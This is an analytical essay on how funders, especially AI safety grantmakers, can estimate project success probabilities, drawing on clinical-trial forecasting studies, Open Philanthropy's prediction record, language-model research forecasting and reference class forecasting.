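| Organization or project | Outcome required by the end of 2028 | Donor gives nothing | Donor gives the full amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 legislators from other G7 countries or the European Parliament sign its statements | 39% | 70% |
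| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | 57% | 83% |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups or researchers build on or cite its new research | 37% | 59% |
| Token taxes | An official government document or proceeding cites its policy memo | 41% | 62% |
| Palisade Research | Two congressional hearings or US government publications cite its new findings | 40% | 59% |
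| AI Digest | Three government bodies, national news outlets or policy processes cite it | 47% | 65% |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build substantially on its new research | 38% | 55% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | A recognized outside body uses, pilots or cites its proof-of-training work | 11% | 27% |
| Foresight Institute AI Nodes | Outside safety groups or researchers adopt two pieces of work from its residencies | 16% | 29% |
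| Thane Ruthenis | A recognized safety group or researcher adopts new work on world-models | 21% | 34% |
| Abram Demski | Two safety groups or researchers adopt his work on tiling agents | 22% | 33% |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or government institutes document using its tools in official evaluations | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognized safety groups or researchers adopt two pieces of work from its next camp | 16% | 26% |
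| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its new research as a basis for action | 12% | 21% |
| AI Futures Project | Its new materials appear in two official government settings | 43% | 52% |
| PauseAI US | Ten sitting members of Congress sign its public letter | 7% | 15% |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups or researchers use or extend its methods | 46% | 49% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | 78% | 81% |

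The average forecast chance of success is 33% with no donation and 47% with full funding. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about six of the 18 projects will succeed without this donor's money. Funding everything would cost about $15.8 million and add between two and three successes, at roughly $6 million each. This estimate assumes that the separate effects add up and counts a signed letter and a new evaluation tool as equally valuable.

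The probabilities depend on the test as much as on the project. Most of the projects need at least two qualifying events to pass, and only work produced after August 1, 2026, counts. A government document citing *AI 2027*, the scenario for which the AI Futures Project is best known, would therefore not help it pass. AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together to do research, gets no credit when an organization hires a participant or when a co-author adopts the work. Leading AI companies already use Transluce's tools privately, according to FutureSearch, but they seldom name such tools in their published evaluations. A funder who counts private use as uptake would need a much higher probability than 21%.

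A low gain from funding also doesn't always mean that a project is weak. Timaeus has merged into a larger organization with substantial funding, so one more donation would make little difference.

The sample is not random, because FutureSearch left out proposals that did not fit its definition of uptake, such as a shared workspace and a show meant to raise awareness of AI risk. FutureSearch also sells the forecasting tool it was demonstrating. The company reports that its system beats general-purpose AI agents on thousands of other questions, but nobody can test these 18 forecasts yet.

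An applicant's own figures can raise an estimate, as a comparison of FutureSearch with Claude Code shows. ControlAI said more than 125 British and 30 Canadian legislators supported it. Claude Code used those counts and estimated a 55% chance of success without a donation. FutureSearch counted only individually listed, sitting members of national parliaments, put the current total at 120 to 130, and estimated 39%.

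### Can grantmakers learn without seeing outcomes?

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group that had run out of money published a long criticism of AI safety funders. The critic argued that grantmakers can spend years on the job without getting much better at it, because they may never find out whether a grant helped prevent an AI catastrophe. They can easily count publications and citations, but these may have little to do with safety. A funder that fights malaria, by contrast, can see whether malaria falls and gradually learn which grants work.

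The critic wanted funders to publish their criteria, score each application against them and measure results where possible. Several of the funders had turned down the critic's group, which gives the critic a motive to fault them, but the argument does not depend on the group's case.

One grantmaker replied that grantees would chase whatever a funder measured, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. Another grantmaker said that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate well that funders mostly had to rely on judgment. A defender of the Long-Term Future Fund said in the discussion of *Review of Past Grants* that rigorous analysis of the kind available for global health charities did not exist for work on the long-term future, and that donors who insisted on it should not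 give to the fund.

As a partial substitute for outcome data, the fund relied on people who spent most of their time on AI safety research, policy or running organizations, and only a minority of it on grants. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* argues that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with the work itself. Such experience may well improve a grantmaker's judgment, but nobody can check whether it does without a record of outcomes. One early manager planned to review past grants when the grantees applied again. Those reviews would inform a real funding decision, but they would miss people who gave up and never reapplied.

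Some funders look back more systematically. Coefficient Giving scores its staff's predictions, and GiveWell reviews past grants and applies what it learns to current investigations.

Funders can observe the earlier levels of success, although the critic is right about large payoffs. Sempere judged 17 of 23 grants with little more than a search engine, and Alexander learned about most of the ACX projects by sending an email.

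Better data on grant outcomes would not have to cost much. One suggestion on the EA Forum was to send each grantee an automatic form that repeats the aims in their application and asks what happened, with random checks to encourage honest answers. Another was to spend 2% of the grant money on outside evaluation. For the Long-Term Future Fund, that would have been about $700,000 over its lifetime, or roughly $850 per grant.

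## Do applicants and funders overestimate the chance of success?

Applicants overestimate their chance of success, most of all when they forecast whether they will finish on time. In a survey, researchers running clinical trials gave their trials an average 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% did. Forecasts look much more accurate in the best public record from a funder, where about half of the predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff made about their grants came true, close to what the staff expected. But the staff chose what to predict and scored most of the predictions themselves, so we can't conclude from these two records that funders forecast better than applicants.

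### Researchers' forecasts of their own trials

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) searched ClinicalTrials.gov for new trials between 2013 and 2017. Within about six months of each trial's registration, they emailed the principal investigator (the researcher in charge) to ask for the probability of three events: a statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome, recruitment of as many patients as planned, and closure by the originally registered date.

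| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 16 points |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 36 points |
| Closure on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 59 points |

In the four-level scheme, recruitment and timing are part of delivery, while a significant benefit is a result. Researchers forecast their own schedule much worse than they forecast whether a drug works, even though they have more control over the schedule. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when similar projects have run late, as Kahneman's textbook team did.

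Benjamin and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, where lower is better, for the investigators and for a rule that always forecasts the base rate.

| Event | Base rate | Investigators' score | Base-rate rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 48.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 54.0% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Closure on time | 27.3% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

Although the investigators knew their trials in detail, the base rate was as accurate as their forecasts on the first question and much more accurate on the other two. On timing, they would have scored better, at about 0.46, if they had all given their average forecast of 72% for every trial.

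The investigators' forecasts of the main result were somewhat informative. If we pick one trial that showed a benefit and one that did not, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time. For forecasts of whether a trial would close on time, the figure was 55%, barely better than chance. An applicant's estimate of the chance of a good result may therefore help a funder rank proposals, even if the estimate is too high.

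More than half of the investigators put the chance of full recruitment at 90% or higher, and 22% put the chance of a significant benefit that high. Benjamin and colleagues point out that such high forecasts rarely make sense for a significant benefit. A trial with 80% power has only an 80% chance of detecting the treatment's effect, even when the effect is as large as the researchers assumed.

Some of the gap may come from strict scoring. A trial that recruited 99 of 100 patients failed the recruitment test, and a trial that closed a day late failed the timing test. Investigators may have had a looser standard in mind when they answered.

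The response rate was also low, with 740 of 4,443 investigators replying (16.7%), and respondents received no payment for accurate answers. They resembled a random sample of 100 non-respondents in their publication records and in most features of their trials, but they may still have been unusually optimistic or careless. The sample of primary outcomes includes only trials that had reported results by mid-2019. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that successful trials report sooner, in which case the true gap for primary outcomes is larger than 16 points.

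### Why 13% finished on time when the base rate was 27%

The 27.3% base rate for finishing on time, which comes from 7,327 trials registered in the same period, is twice the rate in the survey. The surveyed trials were probably not much slower than the rest, since the two rates differ in whether they include overdue trials. Benjamin and colleagues calculated the base rate only from trials that had listed an actual completion date by December 2019, which leaves out trials that were overdue and still open. The survey rate, based on 536 trials, includes such trials as late.

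The survey's numbers support this explanation. By the time of the analysis, 281 of the surveyed trials had closed or been abandoned. If those included all 72 on-time trials, about 26% of the 281 had closed on time, which is close to the base rate. Including the overdue trials lowers the rate to 13%.

The 13% figure is the better guide for someone about to start a trial, because nobody knows in advance which trials will still be running long after their deadline. A funder that calculates how often its grantees finish on time should likewise count every grant whose deadline has passed, including those that are unfinished.

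### The effects that cancer researchers plan for

Researchers planning a trial must state how large an effect they expect, because this determines how many patients they need. Others can later compare these recorded expectations with the results.

*Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) examined 359 large cancer trials run by research groups under the US National Cancer Institute. The effects matched the researchers' expectations in only 17% of the trials. The overestimates were larger in the trials that were inconclusive, and Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that optimism was partly to blame for those results. If researchers expect too large an effect, they recruit too few patients to detect the real one.

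*Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*, by Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues, repeats the comparison for trials published from 2007 to 2017. It uses hazard ratios, which compare the rate of deaths or relapses under the new treatment with the rate under the old one. A ratio of 0.70 means the rate is 30% lower under the new treatment. In the median trial, the observed ratio was 1.26 times the planned one. A team that planned for 0.70 would therefore typically have found about 0.88, a reduction of 12% instead of 30%.

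Only 24 of the 108 trials (22%) showed a significant benefit. If the planned effects had been real, most should have succeeded, because researchers usually design large trials to have at least 80% power.

But a planned effect may reflect how many patients a team can recruit rather than what it expects to find. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients, so a team that can recruit only 300 people may plan for whatever effect 300 people could reveal, knowing that it is unlikely. Benjamin and colleagues raise this possibility as a reason not to treat large planned effects as proof of optimism. Zakeri and colleagues found that 77% of the trials gave no rationale for the planned effect size, so a reader of the protocol could not tell whether the researchers expected that effect or chose it for convenience. Funders have the same difficulty when they read proposals.

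### Predictions by a funder's own staff

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. When staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the internal write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee reaches a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022) analyzed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them, 382 as true and 361 as false.

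Each range below includes its upper end, so a forecast of exactly 90% belongs to the 80–90% row.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
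| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Staff predictions were well calibrated in most ranges. The main exception Prieto reports is overconfidence above 90%, but only eight predictions, about 1% of the total, fell in that range. Three of the eight were wrong. If each event had really been 95% likely, this many misses would occur less than 1% of the time, so staff were probably overconfident when nearly certain. Eight predictions are too few to show by how much, since the true rate at which such events happen could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 83%.

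Staff mostly used round numbers, so the table implies that their average forecast across all the predictions was roughly 50% to 55%. Since 51% of the predictions came true, the average forecast was at most a few percentage points too high.

The staff's errors look more like overconfidence in both directions than optimism. Their highest forecasts were too high, but their lowest were slightly too low. An optimist would overestimate the chance of good events across the whole range, and almost all the predictions were about hoped-for or neutral events. Open Philanthropy reported in an EA Forum discussion that only 2% had a negative framing.

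The predictions had an average Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. According to Prieto's slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), poor calibration added only 0.004 to this score, so perfect calibration would have improved it to 0.213. The bigger weakness was that staff often could not tell which events would happen. According to Prieto's post, most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make. The slides show no sign of improvement over time.

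### What the funder's record leaves out

The 51% isn't a success rate for grants. Some of the predictions were about whether a grantee would hire staff, whether an expert would rate its work as very good, or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. One was a 20% chance of a vaccine trial that deliberately exposed volunteers to COVID-19. A grant could fail even if most of the predictions about it came true, or succeed even if many were false.

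The same person usually made a prediction and later scored it, because that person was in contact with the grantee. Prieto warns that staff may unintentionally choose events that are easy to predict or settle ambiguous cases in their own favor. The scored predictions may also differ from the unscored ones. Staff had not yet scored 487 overdue predictions, mostly because they wait until a grant comes up for renewal, and had marked another 115 as "not assessed", in some cases because the wording was too vague.

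One reader on the EA Forum suggested having someone else read the write-up and choose the questions, so that staff couldn't avoid the hard ones. Prieto replied that the funder was testing similar ideas, but that outsiders lack context and much of the information is confidential. GiveWell has gone further by publishing the forecasts for each grant on its website. In 2024 it also began inviting outsiders to forecast some of the same questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

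There appears to be no full public update since 2022. The internal review Hickman mentions suggests mild optimism, but Hickman gives its result for only one point on the scale. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026 but says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants.

Even a funder whose estimates are unbiased should expect the grants it selects to do worse, on average, than it estimated, because it selects the projects with the highest estimates, and those tend to be the ones it overestimated most.

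### Do reviewers' scores predict outcomes?

Many funders rely on expert reviewers, whose scores are in effect forecasts of which projects will do best. Outsiders can rarely check these forecasts because, as *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) notes, reviewers' scores and rejected proposals are usually confidential. The paper cites a 2022 analysis of proposals to Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, in which machine learning predicted several measures of project outcomes well. The analysis did not test whether experts' scores would also have predicted them well.

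*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) compared reviewers' scores for 1994 fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Council with scores from several AI models. The average correlation was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking. The best model reached 0.33, which was 56% of the correlation between one reviewer and another. This implies that the correlation between reviewers was about 0.6.

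Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their scores are accurate. Two reviewers may agree because both can recognize promising work, or because both favor applicants from famous laboratories. The closest evidence on accuracy is Jang and Kaplan's study of one investor, whose team scores predicted early fundraising but not long-term success. A funder can't calculate a likelihood ratio for a high score until it checks its own reviewers' scores against outcomes.

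### Forecasts by people with no stake in the project

Outsiders also tend to overestimate research results, which suggests that optimism does not come only from involvement in a project. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied forecasts from a website where researchers ask others to predict their results before publication. The site collected 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. On average, the forecasters overestimated the effects, even though most had no stake in the outcome.

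Benjamin and colleagues cite an earlier study of three neurology trials, which found that the researchers working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. This suggests that replacing the applicant's forecast with an outside expert's may not remove the optimistic bias.

The average of many forecasts was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field did not help. More confident forecasters were less accurate, and the Social Science Prediction Platform calls high confidence "a warning sign".

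*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) collects 104 papers that include forecasts of research results. In one, researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many got back to their owners. Economists expected 69% of people to return a wallet with no money in it and 66% to return one with $94. The actual rates were 39% and 66%. The economists were right about the wallets with money, but they overestimated the return rate for those without money by 30 percentage points and did not predict that money would make people more likely to return a wallet.

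Evans and colleagues also looked at forecasts of whether a published finding would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. The forecasts had a correlation of about 0.5 with the outcomes, so they were useful but far from reliable.

### Can language models do better?

AI research suits this kind of test because many of its results are scores on standard benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had performed better. Some of the ideas were methods for jailbreaking, or getting an AI model to ignore its safety rules.

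Five experts in language AI judged each of 45 pairs of research ideas, and the majority was right on 22 of them (49%), no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on past results and let it look up earlier papers. It was right on 29 pairs (64%), though the difference of seven pairs could be partly luck. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the trained system was right 77% of the time, while standard models did about as well as chance. Complicated mathematics often misled the human experts into choosing an idea that did not work.

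Training seems to matter more than model size. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas. It chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5, a far larger model without this training.

A funder could use such a system to rank similar proposals, but not to estimate the probability of success used in a grant model, because the better of two ideas may still fail. Most of the pairs also came from published work, which leaves out many ideas that failed completely. When Wen and colleagues tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas, its accuracy fell to 64%.

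Clinical trials allow a more direct comparison with base rates. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports that a system built on a language model predicted the success of neuroscience trials significantly better than the standard industry benchmarks. Forecasters can therefore use details of a project to improve on a base rate when they have many past cases to learn from, but AI safety funders have far fewer.

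Predicting what an experiment will find is much harder than choosing between two ideas. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered about 20% correctly. AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored from 14% to 26%, though newer models may do better.

The experts could tell which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they judged impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they judged highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome.

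This seems to conflict with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding that people who were more confident in their own accuracy were less accurate, but Sehwag and colleagues had experts rate how predictable each experiment was. It may therefore be more useful to ask an expert reviewer how predictable a project's outcome is than how confident the reviewer feels.

### Are there good reasons to be optimistic?

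In *The Research Optimist's Defense*, Benjamin and Kimmelman (2016) consider five defenses of unrealistic optimism in clinical research. They find some merit in each but judge all five insufficient. Both later worked on the survey of trial investigators, and its results help test the defenses.

Optimism can be measured objectively across a large group of forecasts, but not from a single one, because a trial with a 90% chance of success can still fail. When 536 forecasts average 72% and the event happens 13% of the time, the forecasts were too high.

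**Researchers aren't used to thinking in probabilities.** The survey gives this some support. Nearly all the answers were multiples of five, and many investigators said 50%, perhaps to mean they had no idea. But confusion alone should produce errors in both directions, and the average forecast was too high for all three events. Some investigators may also have wanted to sound confident. The funder gets a number that is too high whether or not the applicant believes it.

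Optimism is useful because people who knew the true odds might never attempt difficult research. *Rational Optimism* (Wilson and VanderWeele, 2024) makes a philosophical argument that optimism can be rational when it rests on facts about a person's resources and ability to act. By this standard, investigators had the best grounds for optimism about recruitment and timing, which they could influence most, but their forecasts of these had the largest errors.

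Optimism may have helped the researchers achieve more, and the survey can't rule this out because it had no comparison group of researchers with realistic expectations. Even if optimism motivates researchers, a funder does not need to share it. The applicant can aim for 80% while the funder's model uses a lower number. Optimism can also harm other people, since a trial that recruits too few patients exposes them to risk and may not answer its question.

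Reviewers did not discount researchers' promises enough to remove the optimism from the cancer trials that went ahead, though they may have stopped even more optimistic plans. A national institute sponsored the trials, but most protocols gave no rationale for the effects they assumed, and most trials failed to find a significant benefit.

The cancer trials suggest that researchers can get better at predicting effects. Among trials without a significant result, the median ratio of observed to planned effects was 1.30 in Zakeri and colleagues' newer sample, compared with 1.86 for the inconclusive trials in the older one. Different teams made the two measurements, and the newer one excluded trials that had recruited less than 40% of their patients, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Funders can also reduce the harm from overestimates without changing anyone's attitude, for example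 by starting from the base rate.

### Which forecasts are most inflated?

The investigators were most overoptimistic about schedules. On average, their forecast chance of closing on time was more than five times the actual rate, compared with 1.8 times for full recruitment and 1.4 times for a significant benefit. Forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff were roughly right on average, but they were for different and often easier questions.

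One reason for overestimating the chance of success may be that many things have to go right, as in Kahneman and Tversky's example of a building that opens late. A trial closes on time only if ethics approval, recruitment and data collection all stay on schedule.

A late project can still succeed, so the 13% is not a success rate. A funder should ask an applicant for two probabilities, one for finishing by the deadline and one for finishing at all. The first matters most when the work's value depends on timing. For example, a method for checking how developers train AI models would be worth much less if it were finished after governments had settled on their rules.

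None of these studies tested applicants' forecasts of uptake or a large payoff. Those outcomes require more things to go right, including decisions by people outside the project, so applicants may overestimate their chances at least as much. The size of that error is unknown. A funder of AI safety work could start to measure it by recording applicants' forecasts now and checking them when the grants end.

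## Which past projects should an AI safety grant be compared with?

Suppose two researchers ask for $200,000 to spend a year on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Their proposal resembles academic research, high-risk technology programs, new charities and earlier AI safety grants. Success rates for past projects of these kinds range from 14% to 78%. The rates below come from the European Research Council's reviews, Richardson's study of DARPA, AIM's list of outside assessments and Alexander's updates on ACX Grants.

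| Class | Why the proposal belongs in it | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Research Council projects | Original research by scientists | A panel finds a breakthrough or major advance | 78% |
| DARPA programs of 1991 with no head start on adoption | Risky work on new technology | A user or major program adopts a product | 56% (5 of 9) |
| AIM charities launched by early 2023 | Two founders with a small first grant | A favorable outside review or large outside grant | 26% (6 of 23) |
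| AI safety projects in ACX Grants | Same field, small grants | Others use or act on the work | 14% (1 of 7) |

If the funder values success at $500,000, the grant breaks even at a 40% chance of success. Its expected value is $390,000 or $280,000 at the two higher rates, and $130,000 or $70,000 at the two lower ones. Whether the grant looks worthwhile before anyone reads the proposal therefore depends on which reference class the funder uses.

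Some of this spread comes from different definitions of success. The European panels graded the science, while the other three rates measure something closer to uptake. But those three rates still range from 14% to 56%, so even funders who care only about uptake will get different estimates depending on which past projects they compare the grant with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

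### Why probability theory gives no answer

The logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century, in *The Logic of Chance*. Any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. For example, a smoker who runs marathons belongs to two groups with different death rates.

In *The Theory of Probability*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. He also saw that this advice can fail when a case belongs to two classes that have good statistics but whose overlap has none. Suppose that 80 of 100 projects by experienced teams succeeded, as did 20 of 100 projects that tried a new method, and that 20 projects belong to both groups. Those 20 could all have succeeded or all have failed without changing either rate, so the two rates put no limit on the chance that an experienced team will succeed with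 a new method.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that treating probability as a degree of belief doesn't avoid the problem of choosing which past cases to use. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, a funder can put a project's chance of success at 1% or 99%, and the theory doesn't help them make a decision. If beliefs must fit the evidence, the funder still has to decide which past cases count as evidence.

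*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem across a large number of predictions, although they can't solve it for a single case. A funder with hundreds of finished grants could test whether experience, field or budget best predicted success, but it still couldn't prove that it had put any particular grant in the right class.

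### What makes a class useful

Five criteria rule out many poor comparisons:

- Success means the same thing in the class as in the grant model.
- The projects passed a similar selection process before they were funded.
- They started at a similar stage, with similarly experienced teams.
- Someone counted all the attempts, including the failures.
- There are enough cases to estimate a rate.

None of the four classes meets all five criteria. The European projects use the wrong definition of success if the funder wants uptake, and their leaders are among the strongest scientists in Europe. The DARPA rate includes the failures, but it comes from nine programs, and Richardson's team looked for users ten years after the programs began. AIM's charities are small and their total number is known, but they started from ideas that AIM's researchers had already compared with many others. The ACX projects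 are closest in subject, but there are only seven, and none of the grants paid for a specific technical result.

All four rates describe projects that someone chose to fund, so a funder should use them only for proposals that have already passed most of its own screening.

Choosing the wrong stage of development can cause a larger error. In the industry benchmark that Richardson reproduces, treating a "small project" as a "significant development" multiplies its estimated chance of commercial success by 13.

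The charities and the ACX projects are better guides than DARPA to uptake of the interpretability work because their teams and budgets are closer to those of the two researchers. The funder can combine the 26% and 14% rates mathematically instead of choosing between them.

### Narrow classes and broad ones

A narrow class contains projects that closely resemble the proposal, but usually only a few of them. Broadening the class adds cases, including more that differ from the proposal in important ways. The better choice is the class with the smaller total error from having few cases and including dissimilar ones.

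Suppose a project's true chance of success is 30%, and the funder knows of ten past projects with exactly the same chance. Because of luck, the success rate among those ten will typically differ from 30% by about 14 percentage points, using the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a true rate *p* and *n* cases. Now suppose a broader class of 200 projects has a true rate of 40%. Luck adds an error of only about 3 points, but the class's true rate is 10 points too high for this project because its projects are different. The combined error is √(10² + 3²), or between 10 and 11 points, so the broad class is the better guide. It would remain better until its true rate was about 14 points from the project's own.

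The funder can't make this calculation exactly, because it doesn't know how far off the broad class's success rate is. But the example shows why seven very similar grants can be less useful than 100 moderately similar ones.

The trait that defines a reference class may matter more than the number of cases in it. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, tested this on 21,808 US companies, using data from 1950 to 2019. They forecast each company's sales growth from the later growth of past companies that were similar on one trait, such as size or profit margin. They then checked how well the forecast ranges matched actual growth.

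Grouping companies by past changes in profit margin gave the best forecasts. Grouping them by industry, the usual practice, gave the worst at one, three and five years. The size of the group made little difference.

Sales growth is very different from research success, and the test measured whether the forecasts were right on average, not whether they picked out the fastest-growing companies. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that other AI safety projects are the best comparison class just because they share a subject. A team's record, or whether anyone has asked for the work, might predict success better.

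### Giving similar cases more weight

A funder can also keep a broad class of past projects and give more weight to those most similar to the proposed one. The success rate is then the total weight of the successes divided by the total weight of all the projects.

Suppose three past grants closely resemble the proposal and one of them succeeded. Seven others are less similar, and five of those succeeded. The plain success rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If the three similar grants each get a weight of 1 and the others 0.3, the weighted rate is (1 + 1.5) ÷ (3 + 2.1), or 49%.

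*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested this approach on film revenues and found that it predicted them better than standard regression models did. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo explains that volunteers saw only a poster and a short description of each film, then rated how similar it was to 40 others chosen by genre, actors and story line. When the researchers added these ratings to the usual predictors, such as budget, the average error was 25%. A studio head told Lovallo that the studio's own average error was about 100%, and that it normally compared a new film with one or at most two earlier films. The 100% figure was an offhand guess, so it is much weaker evidence for the approach than the comparison with regression models.

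In their other test, Lovallo and colleagues studied private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies, and found that a class of similar cases worked better than a few familiar ones. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which one such team planned an investment step by step and expected a return of about 50%. The team then looked up the most similar investments and found that its forecast was more than double their returns. The gap gave the team a reason to explain why its investment would do so much better than the others, though it didn't prove the forecast wrong.

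Film revenues are public and there are plenty of films, while few AI safety grants have a recorded outcome. A funder could more easily copy the way the ratings were collected, which was from volunteers with no stake in the forecasts. Someone who doesn't know how past grants turned out could rate their similarity to a new proposal, using only the original applications. Otherwise, a grantmaker who likes the proposal may judge the successful grants to be more similar to it.

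### Reference class forecasting for roads and railways

The largest practical test of the outside view comes from public construction. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes reference class forecasting, in which a forecaster finds a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution.

For the UK government, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi compiled reference classes from 172 road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels. They put different types of project in the same class only where tests suggested that the risk of going over budget was similar. A planner who accepts a 50% risk of overspending must add 15% to the estimated cost of a road, or 40% for a railway. A planner who wants to cut the risk to 20% must add 32% for a road, or 57% for a railway.

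Reviewers first used the figures in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Using the rail figures, the reviewers calculated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared cost overruns before and after the UK made reference class forecasting compulsory in 2003, and found that the average fell from 38% to 5%. Of 39 British transport projects, 62% stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. In the US, which did not use the method, 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget, against a target of 70%.

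The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the benefit, because the evaluation has its own reference class problem. The 38% figure covers 50 large public projects, while 35 of the 39 projects behind the 5% figure were roads, and Flyvbjerg found that roads overran by 20% on average, compared with 45% for rail. Park also left out canceled projects. Larger budgets also reduce overruns, even if the work costs just as much.

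The method corrected the average but left large errors for individual projects. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Similarly, a good base rate can be accurate for a portfolio of grants but badly wrong for a single grant.

Other evaluations disagree about how accurate reference class forecasting is. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared it with the most common traditional methods, including Monte Carlo simulation, on real projects and found that it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) calls the method inaccurate for very large public projects.

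### Can a new idea have a reference class?

Critics of the outside view say that it fails when a project is truly new. *The Outside View's Domain*, an essay on a rationality forum, makes this point with an imaginary dialogue. Plato argues that because waking comes from sleep, life must come from death. When the other speaker objects that the two cases differ, Plato accuses him of ignoring the outside view. A record of similar cases is useful only if the same causes are at work, so data on whether students meet homework deadlines is little help in predicting an event with no close precedent.

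An article in McKinsey Quarterly argues that even groundbreaking inventions have a reference class. In the 1970s the music company EMI developed the CT scanner, whose inventor later won a Nobel Prize. No similar product existed, but many companies had entered the medical equipment business without experience, and EMI could have looked at how they fared. Competitors with established sales networks overtook EMI, which eventually left the market at a loss.

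The EMI example is chosen with hindsight. It also shows how much the right reference class depends on the goal. EMI lost money, but CT scanners became a standard part of medicine. A donor who had paid for the invention to help patients would count it as a huge success, so the record of inexperienced equipment makers would have been the wrong class for that donor.

Flyvbjerg takes a position between the two. The outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people running them but use familiar technology. It's harder to apply to unfamiliar technology, and it may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record.

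Parts of the two researchers' project can be compared with past projects. Many small teams have promised a year of work, and many researchers have tested an uncertain hypothesis or tried to get a company to use a new tool. But the critics are right that the large payoff can't be compared this way, because nobody has a record of how often interpretability research prevents an AI disaster.

### Can a funder just choose the class it likes?

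A funder can cite the European panels if it wants to support the two researchers, or the ACX projects if it wants to reject them. Applicants have an even stronger incentive to choose a class of past projects with a high success rate. Flyvbjerg observes that cities competing for rail funding gain nothing by giving honest forecasts if their rivals don't, and grant applicants are in much the same position.

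In McKinsey's podcast, Lovallo advises having everyone, including the final decision-maker, agree on the comparison cases before seeing the result. The UK went further by publishing one set of figures for each type of project. Planners can use a lower figure only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their peers. The reviewers of the Edinburgh tram looked for such evidence and found little.

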